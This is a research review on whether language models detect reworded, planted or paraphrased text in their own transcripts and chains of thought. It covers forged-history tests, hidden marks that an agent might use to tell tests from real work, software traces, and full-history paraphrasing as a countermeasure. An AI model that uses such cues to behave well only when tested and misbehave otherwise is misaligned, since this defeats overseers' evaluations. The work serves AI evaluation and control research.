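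The researchers measured how rewording changed the odds of detection, which are the chance that a model detects the edit divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the text argued for the model's own preference, rewording multiplied the odds by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises a 20 percent chance of detection to 54 percent. The effect was a little smaller when the text argued against the preference. Rewording made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, and four other models detected too few edits for the researchers to estimate an effect.

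More models detected the edits when the changes of style were cruder. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the planted text as pirate talk, in capital letters with many exclamation marks, or in "uwu", a cute internet dialect with stutters and misspellings. Opus 4.5 flagged 88 to 93 percent of these texts. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1 percent of the texts in capitals and 96 percent of those in uwu. Wang and colleagues conclude that models near chance in the main tests can detect edits when the style is different enough. That seems right for Gemma, but DeepSeek V3 flagged only 7.5 percent of the uwu texts and none of the others. The extreme styles may also have led some models to role-play, so the figures are hard to compare with the main results.

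By contrast, when the forger had real answers to copy, detection fell sharply in Opus 4.5 and even further in Sonnet 4.5, where it dropped from 89 to 4 percent for planted reasoning and from 66 to 3 percent for planted openings.

But in these imitation tests, each model was imitating its own style. In the separate test on 198 public conversations, the researchers told some models to write in the style of a different model, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase some of its own replies. Several of the judging models rated these replies slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements, possibly because the attempt to disguise the style left marks too.

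A developer who wants to remove a hidden mark without leaving a trace faces a trade-off in choosing a model to rewrite the transcript. A copy of the agent can best imitate the agent's style, but it may read the mark and carry it over, or add a new one. A different model is less likely to preserve the mark but more likely to change the style. Nobody seems to have tested whether an unrelated model, given enough examples of the agent's writing, could both remove the mark and match the style well.

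### Traces left by software

Rewriting a transcript also passes it through more software, which can leave clues unrelated to the wording. Wang and colleagues found one such clue by accident in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool.

OpenAI's service assigned an identifier to each message GPT-5.2 wrote, and Inspect saved it with the text. When the researchers later reloaded the transcript and sent it to another company's model, Inspect converted the saved data into a string of characters and added it, inside a pair of tags, to the end of the message. The model received the tags as part of the text, but a person checking the transcript in Inspect's viewer would not have seen them.

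Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it had not written a message. In one explanation, it said it would not put hidden tracking data into its replies. When the researchers removed the tags, its attribution rate on ordinary conversations fell from 34 to 10 percent. On software tasks the rate rose from 43 to 51 percent, but that is a difference of only about four transcripts out of 47.

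The join between planted text and the model's own can also reveal an edit. Opus 4.5 mentioned damaged text, such as a missing space after a full stop, in about 7 percent of its explanations for flagging a planted opening. A developer can fix such problems by comparing the exact data sent to the model for edited and unedited transcripts.

### Paraphrases that models miss

Other experiments suggest that models can barely detect paraphrasing. In the earlier test of edited reasoning, DeepSeek R1 could often find the sentence "I'm a pirate!", but when GPT-5-mini had rephrased a sentence, R1 and GPT OSS 120B found it about as often as they would have by guessing.

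*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. In one test, the researchers told each model that someone had paraphrased one step of its reasoning and asked it to find the step. On difficult questions from many subjects, every model found it only a few percent of the time. In a chain of 50 steps, a random guess would be right 2 percent of the time. When the researchers instead inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, the models found it 42.5 to 89.5 percent of the time.

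Paraphrasing more of the text did not make the changes much easier for the models to detect. When GPT-OSS-120B reworded the whole first half of the reasoning, the models' accuracy at telling paraphrased from original reasoning stayed close to 50 percent and was sometimes lower. The models had been warned that someone might have changed their reasoning. In early tests without the warning, they did no better than chance.

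One of the rare successes shows how selective rewording can be detected. Kimi K2.5 had explained each answer option in a list with a sentence that began "This means". The paraphraser changed one of these explanations to a more formal sentence, and Kimi identified it because it broke the pattern. If the paraphraser had reworded the whole list in the same way, no sentence would have stood out.

### Changing two words

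Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and such judges tend to favour their own answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to prevent this bias by making it harder for the judge to recognise its own writing.

The judge models compared answers to questions about long stories and articles. Each answer was a choice with a short explanation. Another model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms, and the researchers could not tell by looking which version was the original. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers, and the drop was largest for the stronger judges. In four models that the researchers added later, the drop was only about 1 to 3 percentage points.

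In the next experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected this to make the judge's own answer even harder to recognise, but recognition improved. With no difference in style to go by, the judge seems to have picked the answer it agreed with.

The researchers also asked another model to restyle code without changing what it did. This reduced recognition in most comparisons, though many of the groups were small. The researchers discarded the roughly 2 percent of restyled programs whose output differed from the original's. A developer who restyled an agent's code would need a similar check, because changing what the code does would be a substantive edit.

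### Noticing without reporting

These experiments rely mostly on models' answers to questions, which may understate what the models have registered. Cetoli (2026) measured both in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. He replaced "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", every time a model wrote it, and let the model continue from the altered text. He tested 19 open models on 100 simple factual questions.

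Cetoli then looked at surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token it wrote next. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an undisturbed answer. The increase ranged from 0.06 to 0.54, so the models typically gave their next tokens 6 to 42 percent less probability.

Fewer than 0.1 percent of the replies stated that someone had substituted a word. Many more, up to 46 percent for one model, commented that a word was out of place, but they usually gave a false explanation, such as a typing error or a joke. The model with the largest rise in surprisal, gpt-oss-20B, did so in only 13 percent of its replies, so the size of the internal effect poorly predicted what a model would write.

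A good paraphrase should disturb a model far less than a random noun in place of "the", because it keeps the grammar intact. G. and Lindsey found that a model's internal activity still differs when it reads another model's fluent text instead of its own. They gave Llama-3.1-70B conversations in which the assistant's replies were either its own or a small Qwen model's. The patterns of activity that represented surprise and uncertainty were almost unrelated in the two cases, though the chat format was the same. The small model's replies probably differed in quality as well as style, and the researchers did not test paraphrases of Llama's own text.

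A model could therefore behave differently after a reworded history without reporting that anything had changed. Comparing its behavior across matched histories could reveal the difference, though questioning the model might not.

### How the results fit together

A model seems to detect rewording only if it has a clear expectation of the text's style and the rewording departs far enough from it. The Claude models in Wang and colleagues' tests apparently had such an expectation. The four models tested by Napa and colleagues were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, so they seem to have relied on general oddity, which a smooth paraphrase lacked, instead of a sense of their own style.

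The kind of text matters too. One reworded sentence is a small clue in a long, untidy chain of thought, whereas a short reply about scarves and origami is more polished, and the rewording covered all of the planted part. Napa and colleagues suspect the leading closed models would do best, but could not test them because the companies do not let outsiders insert text into the models' reasoning.

Mahbub and Feng found that rewording lowered recognition, while Wang and colleagues found that it raised detection. These results are consistent, because in both cases rewording made a model less likely to treat the text as its own. This counted as a success in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the text was a forgery, and as a mistake in Mahbub and Feng's, where the model had really written it. A model that reads its own genuine messages in another model's words may wrongly conclude that they are forgeries.

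### Rewriting everything

The obvious remedy is to paraphrase every message, in ordinary use as well as in tests. The developer would make any changes of substance first, then run the whole history through the same paraphraser so that genuine and false messages had the same style. The agent might well notice that its history had been rewritten, but this would be true in real work as well as in tests, so it couldn't use the rewriting to tell them apart. Nor could it tell from the style which messages had changed in substance.

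If paraphrasing nearly always destroys the mark, an agent that misbehaves only after finding it intact will almost never misbehave, which is what the developer wants. But an agent that believes edits are rare might take the risk without finding a mark. Paraphrasing therefore deters misbehavior better if the agent has reason to think edits are common.

Paraphrasing all the unedited text would be hard, because code, file paths and tool calls often have to stay exactly as they were. A mark in any of them could still show that a message is genuine. In the example, even with 99 percent of the unedited messages paraphrased, a surviving mark would still reduce the chance of an edit from 10 to 3 percent. A developer could make such marks less informative by making sure that false messages contain code and tool calls written by the agent itself.

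Paraphrasing also leaves contradictions in the content. In one of Napa and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B received reasoning from another model and noticed that the labels of the answer options were mixed up. Kimi K2.5 detected a deleted step because the reasoning went from option G straight to option I. Rewording all of both histories would not have hidden either problem. Mahbub and Feng's judges got better at recognising their own answers once they could no longer rely on style. An agent whose entire history was in somebody else's words might likewise pay more attention to whether it would have made the same decisions.

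Rewriting transcripts would also have drawbacks for an honest agent. It could no longer use style to notice that an outsider had forged one of its messages, and it might start to doubt decisions it had really made. Merely warning Opus 4.5 about planted text made it more likely to abandon its own genuine answers. An agent that always read its past in another model's words would have more reason to doubt it, and might waste time rechecking correct work. The developer could tell the agent that it rewords every transcript and keeps the originals, and let the agent ask for the exact text when a detail matters. However, any original the developer returned would still contain its hidden mark.
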